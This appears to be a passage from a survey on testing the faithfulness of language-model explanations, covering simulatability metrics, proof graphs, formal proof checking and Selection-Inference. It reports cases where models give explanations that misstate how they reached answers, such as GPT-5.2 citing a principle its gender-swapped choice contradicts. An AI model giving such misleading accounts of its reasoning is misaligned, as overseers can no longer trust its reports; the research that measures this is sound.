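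Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They don't consider it a fault, since human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. But when an explanation leaks, a correct prediction says little about the rest of its content. They therefore score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately:

1. Train an observer, in their case a T5 model, to predict the explained model's answers. It predicts each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
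2. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, count it as leaking.
3. In each group, subtract the accuracy with the question alone from the accuracy with both.
4. Average the two differences, giving each group the same weight.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| | Answers | Right from the question | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 78 | 22.5 points |
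| Not leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 points |

The observer's overall accuracy rises 16 points, from 74% to 90%. The leakage-adjusted score is only (22.5 − 10) / 2 = 6.25, because the explanations that didn't give away the answer lowered the observer's accuracy by 10 points.

The adjustment changes which explanations score best. On CoS-E, the observer was most accurate (92.31%) with a T5 model that wrote its explanations after choosing its answers, but those explanations had an adjusted score of −1.31. A system that wrote an explanation for every answer choice and then picked one scored 10.32, and human explanations scored 14.73. Hase and colleagues found that leakage was the strongest predictor of how highly crowdworkers rated an explanation.

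A drawback of the equal weighting is that if 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%. The adjustment also conflicts with the requirement in *FRAME* that a bare label earn the best possible score.

### Predicting the answer to a new question

Leakage is a smaller problem if the reader has to predict the model's answer to a different question, because the explanation then helps only if it contains something that applies beyond the original case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this kind of prediction counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Predicting answers to new questions is also closer to how people use explanations, since they don't want to read one for every answer.

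In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader of this explanation would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation and kept those whose answers a reader could infer from the explanation. They measured precision, the share of these questions for which the reader's inference matched the model's actual answer. On yes/no questions, precision was between 77% and 84% for explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Whether the model explained before or after answering made no clear difference. The study didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanations, so these figures don't show how much the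 explanations helped.

An explanation's precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found it (correlation 0.012). The raters' judgements correlated with each other at 0.388, so noisy ratings don't account for this. Training a model to write explanations that people like might therefore not make the model easier to predict.

The choice of new questions also affects the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises an example in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The reader must then predict how the model will answer whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't cover dollar bills, so the reader has to guess what the model has learned about them.

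### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing baseline and takes its new questions from existing datasets. The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets contain records about people, such as patients or employees, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas. With the heart disease records, for example, the test works as follows:

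1. The model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second language model, the predictor, receives both descriptions and the first answer. It predicts the answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
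4. The first model answers for the second patient, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors. They report the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the normalised gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. This means that the predictor makes about 27% fewer errors with the explanations than without them. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the predictor did better without the explanations.

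The gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows five of them, with all figures in percent.

| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

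Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. The highest gain came from a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters. Gains varied more between datasets than between models, averaging 42.8% on diabetes records and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative gains, as low as −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

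Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change too often, and correcting this accounted for some of the gain. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the explanations reduced this to 18.2%. Any text that made the first answer seem well founded might have a similar effect. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly predicted a change less often and also benefited less from the explanations. Their normalised gains work out at about 23% to 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three.

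### A principle that changed with the genders

The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Across the ten models with listed figures, this happened in 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B) of cases. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

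In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, following the same principle would have meant going straight on and killing the four women. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

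This resembles the nursing example, where gender also affected the choice, but the evidence is weaker because each model answered each question only once. It also wasn't typical of the other datasets. When models predicted a person's income, explanations were more often misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age.

### Does the gain come from self-knowledge?

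An explanation may help a reader predict a model just by repeating common knowledge about the task. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), a language model explained the decisions of simple classifiers on three well-known datasets. The model had no tools for examining the classifiers, but its explanations scored 0.74 on a prediction test where chance is 0.5. A method that checked its claims by running the classifier scored 0.70. One of the datasets was the diabetes records on which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found its largest gain. A sensible account of what causes diabetes will fit almost any good classifier trained on such records.

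The baseline in that paper accounts for information the predictor already uses, but an explanation can still prompt the predictor to use other information it already has. To check for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models of each family.

| | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
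|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The researchers base their claim that models have privileged self-knowledge on these differences. The Gemma models write no hidden reasoning before they answer, so access to such reasoning can't explain their advantage. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when a different model had written the explanation, so most of what helps the predictor is not specific to the model it is predicting.

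The remaining tenth doesn't have to come from introspection either. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then picked a second employee with more education and longer tenure, and the models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when given that model's own explanation, but were wrong when given the other model's.

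This could mean each model detected what had influenced its answer. It could also mean that GPT-5.2 has learned to associate short tenure with leaving, and that this association shapes both its answers and anything it writes about why people leave. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could tell a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 that somebody else had predicted the employee would leave, and ask it to explain why. If this explanation predicted GPT-5.2's answers equally well, the advantage would come from the model's general associations and not from knowledge of how it reached a particular answer.

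### The objection that current tests don't suit these explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable*, the position paper from July 2026, doubts that models have such self-knowledge. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit their explanations, and raises three objections to tests that alter the input:

- A model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
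- Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and artificially edited texts may contain patterns that it can exploit.

The position paper leaves simulatability out of its discussion on the grounds that simulatability is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Its objections can still be applied to the prediction test, but they are less serious there. Random answers make a model harder to predict, so they lower the gain and can't explain why it was positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates the size of this effect for two models. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, well above the measured gains of about 35%.

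They also tried three versions of the prompt on Qwen3-32B, each giving the model a different role, such as physician or cardiologist. The gain stayed between 26% and 30%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, though it doesn't rule out sensitivity to commas. The third objection is weaker because the second patient comes from a real dataset, although a model could still answer from general knowledge.

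The position paper recommends treating explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reasoned. This is sensible for a doctor weighing a diagnosis, who can check the argument against the patient. It is less useful to someone auditing the model, and the paper itself accepts that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### A correct rule and a different computation

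*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. It also treats a gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness, which falsely assumes the reverse, that any explanation that lets an observer predict the model must be faithful.

Suppose a model sends a numbered parcel to van A if dividing its number by nine leaves no remainder, and to van B otherwise. Its explanation for sending parcel 738 to van A is that the digits add up to 18, a multiple of nine. A reader who learns this rule can predict where every other parcel will go, so the gain is 1. The rule correctly describes the model's behaviour but not its computation, because the model never adds the digits. The two methods agree for every whole number, so testing more parcels could not reveal the difference. Researchers would need evidence about the model's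 intermediate steps.

The rule an explanation states and the rule the model follows usually agree on some inputs and differ on others, so the choice of test inputs matters. Kim and colleagues show two game-playing programs that take the same action in the same situation for different reasons. Testing them in other situations can tell them apart. Pairs taken from real records may rarely distinguish two rules if the features those rules use usually occur together. If most new employees are also young, an explanation that wrongly cites age will predict many of the same answers as one that correctly cites tenure.

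An accurate explanation can also have no predictive value, for instance if it states only what the reader already assumed.

A failed prediction can be more informative than a successful one. If GPT-5.2 reliably swerves when the genders are swapped, "not taking active measures" can't be the whole reason for its first choice. If it had gone straight both times, it might have been following that principle or any other rule that gives the same result.

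### Highlights and free text under the same test

Researchers can compare forms of explanation directly by testing how much each helps the same predictor, since they can turn a highlight into a sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did this with 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. The predictor, GPT-5 mini, received an explanation of a model's first answer and had to predict the second. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

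| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highlighted words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highlight reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Free text written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A highlighted sentence helped the predictor more than a free-text explanation written after the answer, while highlighted single words barely helped. Chain of thought helped most, but much of its advantage came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning text noted that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the predictor then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That information would help to predict any competent model. Llama's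 reasoning texts also added an average of 18.2 points when the predictor used them for the other two models, about three-quarters of what they added for Llama itself.

The ranking may not hold for other tasks. On the patient and employee records and the moral dilemmas, explanations written for the user were more useful for predicting the Qwen 3 models than their chains of thought were. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

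### People as predictors

Language models may use explanations differently from people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they saw explanations.

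For people, accuracy fell slightly on one of the seven types of follow-up question and stayed the same on another, although the paper's abstract describes a consistent improvement for people and language models alike. The language models used as observers gained about 15 to 30 points on average, and their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which used only language models as predictors, may therefore be much larger than people would achieve.

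The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

An earlier study, Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), also found few benefits. It tested five explanation methods with people, on text and tables of data. LIME clearly helped with tables but not with text, and people's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped them. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people in that study predicted 81.9% of answers correctly with LIME and 70.7% without an explanation, with wide margins of error.

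Some human studies compare highlights with free text, but they measure preference or reliance instead of prediction. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants strongly preferred written explanations of fake-review detection to highlighted words, though some wanted both. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people relied too heavily on an AI system more often when it gave written explanations than when it gave highlights. They attribute this to highlights taking less effort to understand, which makes a wrong answer easier to catch.

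## Proof graphs: what they contain and how they are scored

A proof graph must show how the facts behind an answer fit together, whereas a paragraph can name them all and leave the reader to work out the connections. The graph's nodes are statements, and each inference step leads from one or more premises to a conclusion, which can serve as a premise for further steps. No path may lead from a statement back to itself, because the statement would then be part of its own support. This makes the structure a directed acyclic graph.

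The following small proof adapts an example from *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020). A text gives two facts, that Charlie is big and that Charlie is blue. It also gives three rules: blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are both kind and young are quiet. The question is whether Charlie is quiet.

1. Charlie is blue. (fact)
2. Charlie is kind. (from 1 and the rule about blue people)
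3. Charlie is young. (from 2 and the rule about kind people)
4. Charlie is quiet. (from 2, 3 and the rule about people who are kind and young)

Two branches meet at statement 4, which requires Charlie to be both kind and young. The proof uses statement 2, "Charlie is kind", twice, once to show that he is young and again to show that he is quiet. A tree would have to repeat this statement, because each statement in a tree supports only one conclusion.

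A highlight would mark every sentence except the one about Charlie being big, but it wouldn't show how the marked sentences combine. A free-text explanation might be "Charlie is quiet because he is blue, which makes him kind and young". This doesn't show that his youth follows from his kindness, or that his quietness depends on both. A reader who doubts that kind people are always young can see from the graph that, without this rule, statement 2 still stands but statements 3 and 4 lose their support.

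### From lists of facts to proofs

Many datasets of structured explanations contain something simpler than a proof. Wiegreffe and Marasović list several that explain an answer with a chain of facts, such as QASC, which gives two facts for each science question. A bare chain leaves out the intermediate conclusions, so the reader has to combine the facts to reach the answer.

WorldTree, which Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) built for 1,680 elementary science questions, adds links between the facts. Every sentence in an explanation must share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence. One question is what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapour. The explanation includes a definition of boiling, the fact that water is a liquid, and the sentence "To add means to increase". Jansen and colleagues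 call the last sentence "lexical glue" because it only connects the wording of other sentences.

A shared word suggests that two sentences are about the same thing, but it doesn't make one a premise for the other. Sometimes the sentences aren't even about the same thing. Jansen and colleagues mention systems that connect a sentence about Apple computers to the question of whether apples are a fruit.

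They also point out that the right amount of detail depends on the reader. A teacher who asks why thick bark helps a tree survive a forest fire may need to hear only that bark is a protective covering. A five-year-old may also need to hear that fire harms living things and that a tree is a living thing. WorldTree's explanations are meant for someone who knows slightly less than the five-year-old, and they average 6.3 sentences. Any proof graph has to leave some detail out, so a missing statement is not necessarily an error.

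*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a dataset that adds the intermediate conclusions between the facts and the answer. For example, one step combines "a reflective object reflects light" and "a mirror is a reflective object" to conclude "a mirror reflects light". Each step must be something a person would typically infer, which is a looser standard than logical necessity. Three annotators wrote 1,840 trees in about 600 hours. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps.

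The proofs in ProofWriter are stricter. The facts and rules come from small logic programs translated into English, so a computer can determine exactly what follows from them.

| | What a link means | Conclusions in between | How to check a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | Both facts support the answer | No | Human judgement |
| Explanation graph (WorldTree) | Two sentences share a word | No | Compare the words |
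| Entailment tree (EntailmentBank) | A person would typically infer the conclusion | Yes | Human judgement |
| Rule-based proof (ProofWriter) | A stated rule gives the conclusion | Yes | Run a logic program |

### Scoring an entailment tree

In EntailmentBank's three tasks, a system receives a question, its correct answer, and a hypothesis that combines the two into a statement. It has to build a tree that ends in the hypothesis. The tasks differ in the facts it receives:

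1. Only the facts used in the annotator's tree.
2. The same facts mixed with irrelevant ones, 30 sentences in total.
3. The whole collection of science facts. Most of it comes from WorldTree's second version, which has about 9,000 facts according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

A program then compares the system's tree with the annotator's. It first pairs up the intermediate conclusions according to the facts they rest on. If one conclusion rests on facts 1 and 2 and another on facts 1, 2 and 3, they share two of three facts, an overlap of 2/3. Each conclusion in the system's tree is paired with the one in the annotator's tree that has the greatest overlap. The program then computes four scores:

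- **Leaves:** did the system use the right facts?
- **Steps:** does each step have exactly the same premises as the matching step in the annotator's tree?
- **Intermediate conclusions:** is the wording close enough in meaning, according to a separate language model?
- **Overall:** is everything right? One mistake anywhere gives a score of 0.

The first three scores use F1, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the system's items that are right and R is the share of the annotator's items that the system found. The table shows the results in percent for an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained to write whole trees.

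| Facts supplied | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right ones | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| Right and irrelevant ones | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| Whole collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

These results are from 2021 and don't indicate what current models can do, but they separate finding the facts from combining them. Finding them was a large part of the problem in the third task, where the search component retrieved only 66.1% of the facts needed. In the first task, T5 had all the right facts and still got only about half of the steps right. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, it picked the correct facts, so a highlight of them would have looked perfect. But it then combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and wrongly concluded that the person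 outside can see the person inside.

### One reference tree, many valid proofs

Under the steps score, a tree is wrong if its structure differs from the annotator's. Suppose the annotator derives the hypothesis from three facts in one step, while a system first combines facts 1 and 2 into an intermediate conclusion, then combines that conclusion with fact 3. The system's tree gets 100% for leaves and 0% for steps, although it may be just as valid and show more of the reasoning.

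The number of alternative trees grows quickly with the number of facts. Any two facts can be joined with "and", so there are 4 ways to group three facts into a tree and 26 ways to group four. Trees in EntailmentBank average between four and five facts. Many of these groupings would be valid, though not all would make good explanations.

Dalvi and colleagues knew about this problem. They judged 50 trees from the first task by hand and found 58% fully correct, while the automatic score was about 35%. For the third task, they removed facts similar to the annotator's from the collection so that systems couldn't build a different valid tree. This makes the automatic score more accurate but the task less realistic.

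Matching the reference doesn't guarantee validity either. A language model compares the tree's conclusions with those in the reference, and when Dalvi and colleagues checked this model against 300 human judgements, it accepted about 20% of the sentences that people considered wrong. A tree can therefore get full marks even if one of its intermediate conclusions is faulty.

ProofWriter gives a system credit for producing any possible proof, rather than requiring it to match a single reference. This works because its worlds are small enough for a computer to list every proof, even though some questions have more than 3,000. Nobody can make such a list for questions about evaporation or forest fires.

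### Two ways to produce the same proof

Tafjord and colleagues trained two versions of ProofWriter. The all-at-once version reads the facts, rules and question, then writes its answer and a complete proof as a single output. The answer comes before the proof. The iterative version builds its proofs from single inferences:

1. The model reads the facts and rules, without the question, and writes one new statement that follows from them, along with the facts and rule that support it.
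2. A program adds this statement to the text and runs the model again.
3. This continues until the model outputs "None".
4. The program looks for the statement in question among the results. If it is there, the answer is "true". If its negation is there, the answer is "false". Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The researchers tested both versions on questions that need proofs up to depth 5, where depth is the number of inferences on the longest path. They trained the iterative version only on examples up to depth 3. When they trained the all-at-once version on proofs up to depth 5, both wrote accurate proofs, and the all-at-once version did slightly better on the deepest questions. The two versions differed greatly when the researchers trained both only up to depth 3. The table shows the results at depth 5 in percent.

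| | Right answer | Right proof |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.7 | 35.1 |
| Iterative | 98.8 | 86.4 |

The all-at-once version gave a right answer with a wrong proof on more than half of these questions, so it must have had some way of reaching answers that didn't depend on getting the proof right. Its correct proofs may still be faithful, but they are weak evidence of how it found the answers.

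Tafjord and colleagues also checked whether the model would confirm the steps in its own proofs. They gave it the premises of each step separately and asked whether the conclusion followed. At depth 5, 35.1% of the proofs were correct, but only 16.4% were both correct and fully confirmed, so more than half of the correct proofs contained at least one step that the model didn't confirm.

Tafjord and colleagues call iterative proofs faithful by definition because the model generated every statement in them and the program takes the answer from those statements. This is an advantage, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the model produces each statement. Each step is a small all-at-once explanation, in which the model can read the entire text and names its own premises. It might write "Charlie is quiet" because "quiet" is a common conclusion in its training data, then cite kindness and youth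 as the reason. Later systems such as Selection-Inference limit what the model can read when it draws a conclusion, and others leave the inference to a logic solver.

An iterative proof also leaves out much of what the model did. The model derives every statement it can before the program looks for the answer, and the finished proof includes only the statements that led to that answer.

### Valid, matching and used

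A proof graph can be judged separately on whether each step is valid, whether the graph matches a reference, and whether the model used it to reach the answer, which is the only one of the three that concerns faithfulness.

Suppose 90% of the training questions about being quiet have the answer "true", and a model has learned to answer "true" whenever a question contains the word "quiet". When asked about Charlie, the model answers "true" and then writes the four-statement proof above. Every step is valid and the graph matches the reference exactly. But the model would have given the same answer without reading the rules, so the proof is an unfaithful explanation.

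Removing "Charlie is blue" from the text could show that this model does not rely on the proof. The proof no longer works without that sentence, so the answer should become "unknown", but the model would still output "true". If the output did change, the model might have used the proof, or it might have learned that "blue" and "quiet" often occur together.

The trees in EntailmentBank can't pass this third test as explanations of how a system found its answer, because the system receives the correct answer before it writes anything. In one demonstration, Dalvi and colleagues' model explained why cheese in a fridge won't melt. It concluded that the cheese would stay cold, added that cold objects don't melt in cold temperatures, and reached the answer it had been given. The tree is a reasonable justification of that answer. If a different model had said that the cheese would melt, the tree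 would help to correct it but wouldn't show where that model went wrong.

If a model reasons incorrectly, a faithful proof graph would include the incorrect step. That graph would probably match no reference, because annotators write proofs of correct answers.

### Reading a chain of thought as a proof

Researchers can convert ordinary reasoning text into a proof graph if its sentences are simple enough. Saparov and He (2022) did this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, using a dataset of short logic puzzles called PrOntoQA. One puzzle states that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are mammals, and that carnivores are not herbivorous. The model has to decide whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. A program translates each sentence of the model's chain of thought into a logical formula and checks three things:

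- **Validity:** does the statement follow from earlier ones? "Every carnivore is a cat" does not.
- **Atomicity:** does it follow in one step? Going directly from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips the statement that Fae is a carnivore.
- **Utility:** does it help to answer the question? "Fae is a mammal" is true, but it leads away from whether Fae is herbivorous.

The best model tested was a version of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. On the longest puzzles, with invented categories such as "wumpus", 93.2% of its steps were valid by the strictest standard. Many of its proofs still failed, usually going wrong first at a step that was valid but unhelpful, and the model often couldn't return to the right line of reasoning. These 2022 results describe the planning ability of very old models, but the distinction between valid and useful steps still applies.

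Saparov and He count a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if the text contains invalid steps elsewhere. This makes sense for judging whether the model found a proof, but for judging faithfulness it ignores invalid steps that may have influenced the answer.

In 48 experiments, Saparov and He found that the share of right answers was closely related to the share of correct proofs when they allowed skipped steps. They took this as a sign that the share of right answers is a good measure of reasoning. But a relationship between averages doesn't show that any particular answer came from the proof above it, and another of their results suggests that some didn't. When the puzzles used real categories and true facts, going from three steps to five no longer reduced accuracy. Saparov and He think the model used its background knowledge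 to skip steps. If so, the model didn't rely only on the written proof to reach the answer.

### How well models wrote and checked proofs in 2026

When a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check whether each step is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models this way in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They described a small proof language in the prompt and asked the models to derive a conclusion from premises such as "B implies A" and "not C, or A".

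Each proof went through two checkers. The strict one accepted only proofs that followed every rule of the language. The lenient one allowed slips such as a missing semicolon or "A and B" in place of "B and A", but still rejected conclusions that didn't follow.

They also gave the models finished proofs to check. A model got credit for a faulty proof only if it located the first error. Half of the 300 proofs in one set were faulty, as were 53 of the 300 longer proofs in another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

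| | Writing, lenient | Writing, strict | Checking | Checking long proofs | Long proofs, faulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 60 | 90 | 76 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10 | 23 | 2 | 2 |

The strict and lenient scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 34 points. In one failed proof, the model's argument was sound, but it grouped "A and B and C" as "(A and B) and C", while the language required "A and (B and C)". The lenient score is a better guide to the quality of an explanation for a human reader, but the strict score matters if another program has to accept the proof.

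The last column is the most relevant to anyone who wants a model to catch bad proofs. A model could score 82% on the full set by approving every long proof. On the faulty ones, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 93% to 75%, though with only 53 such proofs the margin of error is about 11 points. Models released since these tests may well do better.

Even a valid formal proof doesn't show how the model determined that the conclusion follows. Three-quarters of the writing problems involve three or fewer basic statements, which can be true or false in at most 2³ = 8 combinations. A model could check every combination, find that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, and then write a step-by-step proof that doesn't mention this check but that both checkers would accept.

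Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a faulty step in a proof and reject the same step when they see it separately, as the all-at-once ProofWriter did with steps that were correct. They measure this with a stability index. If r is the share of a model's judgements in one task that conflict with its judgements in another, the index is

1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6

A model with no conflicts scores 1, while one with conflicts in 10% of cases scores 0.77, because the formula penalises even a few conflicts heavily. Reported instability is high even among the best models. A step that the model rejects elsewhere may be a writing error, or the model may have generated it to connect two statements it had already chosen. The conflict alone doesn't show which, but either way the step is poor evidence of what the model would infer from those premises.

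No program can check whether a conclusion follows in a proof written in ordinary language, so many systems use another language model as a reviewer. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested such a reviewer on graphs of human arguments into which they had inserted structural errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 97% of the cycles, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on about 6% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. An ordinary program finds every cycle in about a millisecond and objects to none of the correct graphs. Bąba and Chudziak recommend using the program to check structure and the language model only to check meaning, such as whether one statement supports another. Their experiment didn't measure how reliably the model checks meaning.

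## Systems that must answer through their proof

A model can write a valid proof for an answer it reached in some other way. To prevent this, researchers can build a system that can answer only through its proof, just as a select-predict model has to answer from its highlight. Creswell and Shanahan (2022) attempted this in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* with Selection-Inference, a method in which one language model chooses premises and another draws conclusions from them.

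### From runways to an answer

One of their questions asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The options are performance feedback for pilots, flight information for passengers, more aircraft and more runways. The system also receives three statements, called the context: runways are one kind of airplane pathway, airports have them, and more pathways usually mean less congestion in an area. It then works as follows:

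1. The selector, a language model, reads the question and the context and picks the first two statements.
2. The inference model reads only these two statements and concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
3. A program adds this conclusion to the context. The selector picks it, along with the statement about pathways and congestion.
4. The inference model concludes that congestion usually decreases as an airport gets more runways.
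5. A third model, the halter, picks the option closest to this conclusion, which is more runways.

The halter also determines when the system stops. After every inference, it receives the question and the new conclusion, and outputs whether they are enough for an answer. If the system reaches its step limit first, it answers "Unknown".

With q for the question and Cₖ for the context at step k, each step is

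sₖ = selector(q, Cₖ), iₖ = inference(sₖ), Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ {iₖ}

where s is the set of selected statements and i is the inference. The original context and the sequence of steps together form a trace. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the original context or is an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection.

The runway trace is connected, but its last inference is not strictly valid. An airport could build a new runway over its taxiways, so more runways don't necessarily mean more pathways. The inference does meet EntailmentBank's looser standard, which is only that a person would typically make it.

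Three restrictions make the system answer through its trace:

- The selector outputs only labels such as "sent 3", and a program copies in the matching statements. The selector therefore can't add a fact of its own.
- The inference model never receives the question, so it can't aim its conclusion at a particular answer.
- When the halter chooses an answer, it receives the last inference and the options but not the question. It can't use general knowledge about airports to answer a question it doesn't have.

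The last restriction is weaker on ProofWriter, where the halter receives the question along with the inference. Creswell and Shanahan point out that every statement in that dataset also appears in negated form, so a halter using only the question could reach only 50% accuracy.

### Does the system use its context and its trace?

The full system also tries several selections at each step, and a fourth model scores the resulting traces so the program can keep the best. This search raised accuracy on ProofWriter's five-step questions from 38.4% to 63.4%. Overall, the system answered 88.1% of the ProofWriter questions and 78.1% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly. The EntailmentBank figure is the average of 83.2% with only relevant facts in the context and 72.9% with irrelevant ones added.

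A less restricted system, which wrote the whole proof in one go but used the same halter and search, did almost as well as Selection-Inference on ProofWriter (85.4%) and better on EntailmentBank with irrelevant facts (76.2%). But it made up facts in 40% of those problems, while Selection-Inference made up none.

To test whether the systems used their context, Creswell and Shanahan replaced the context of each EntailmentBank question with that of another question. For ProofWriter, they kept the rules but removed the facts, which makes a valid proof impossible. The table gives accuracy in percent, without search.

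| | EntailmentBank: right context | EntailmentBank: wrong context | ProofWriter: complete | ProofWriter: rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Whole proof, then answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Tree-writing model of Dalvi and colleagues, with answer added | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

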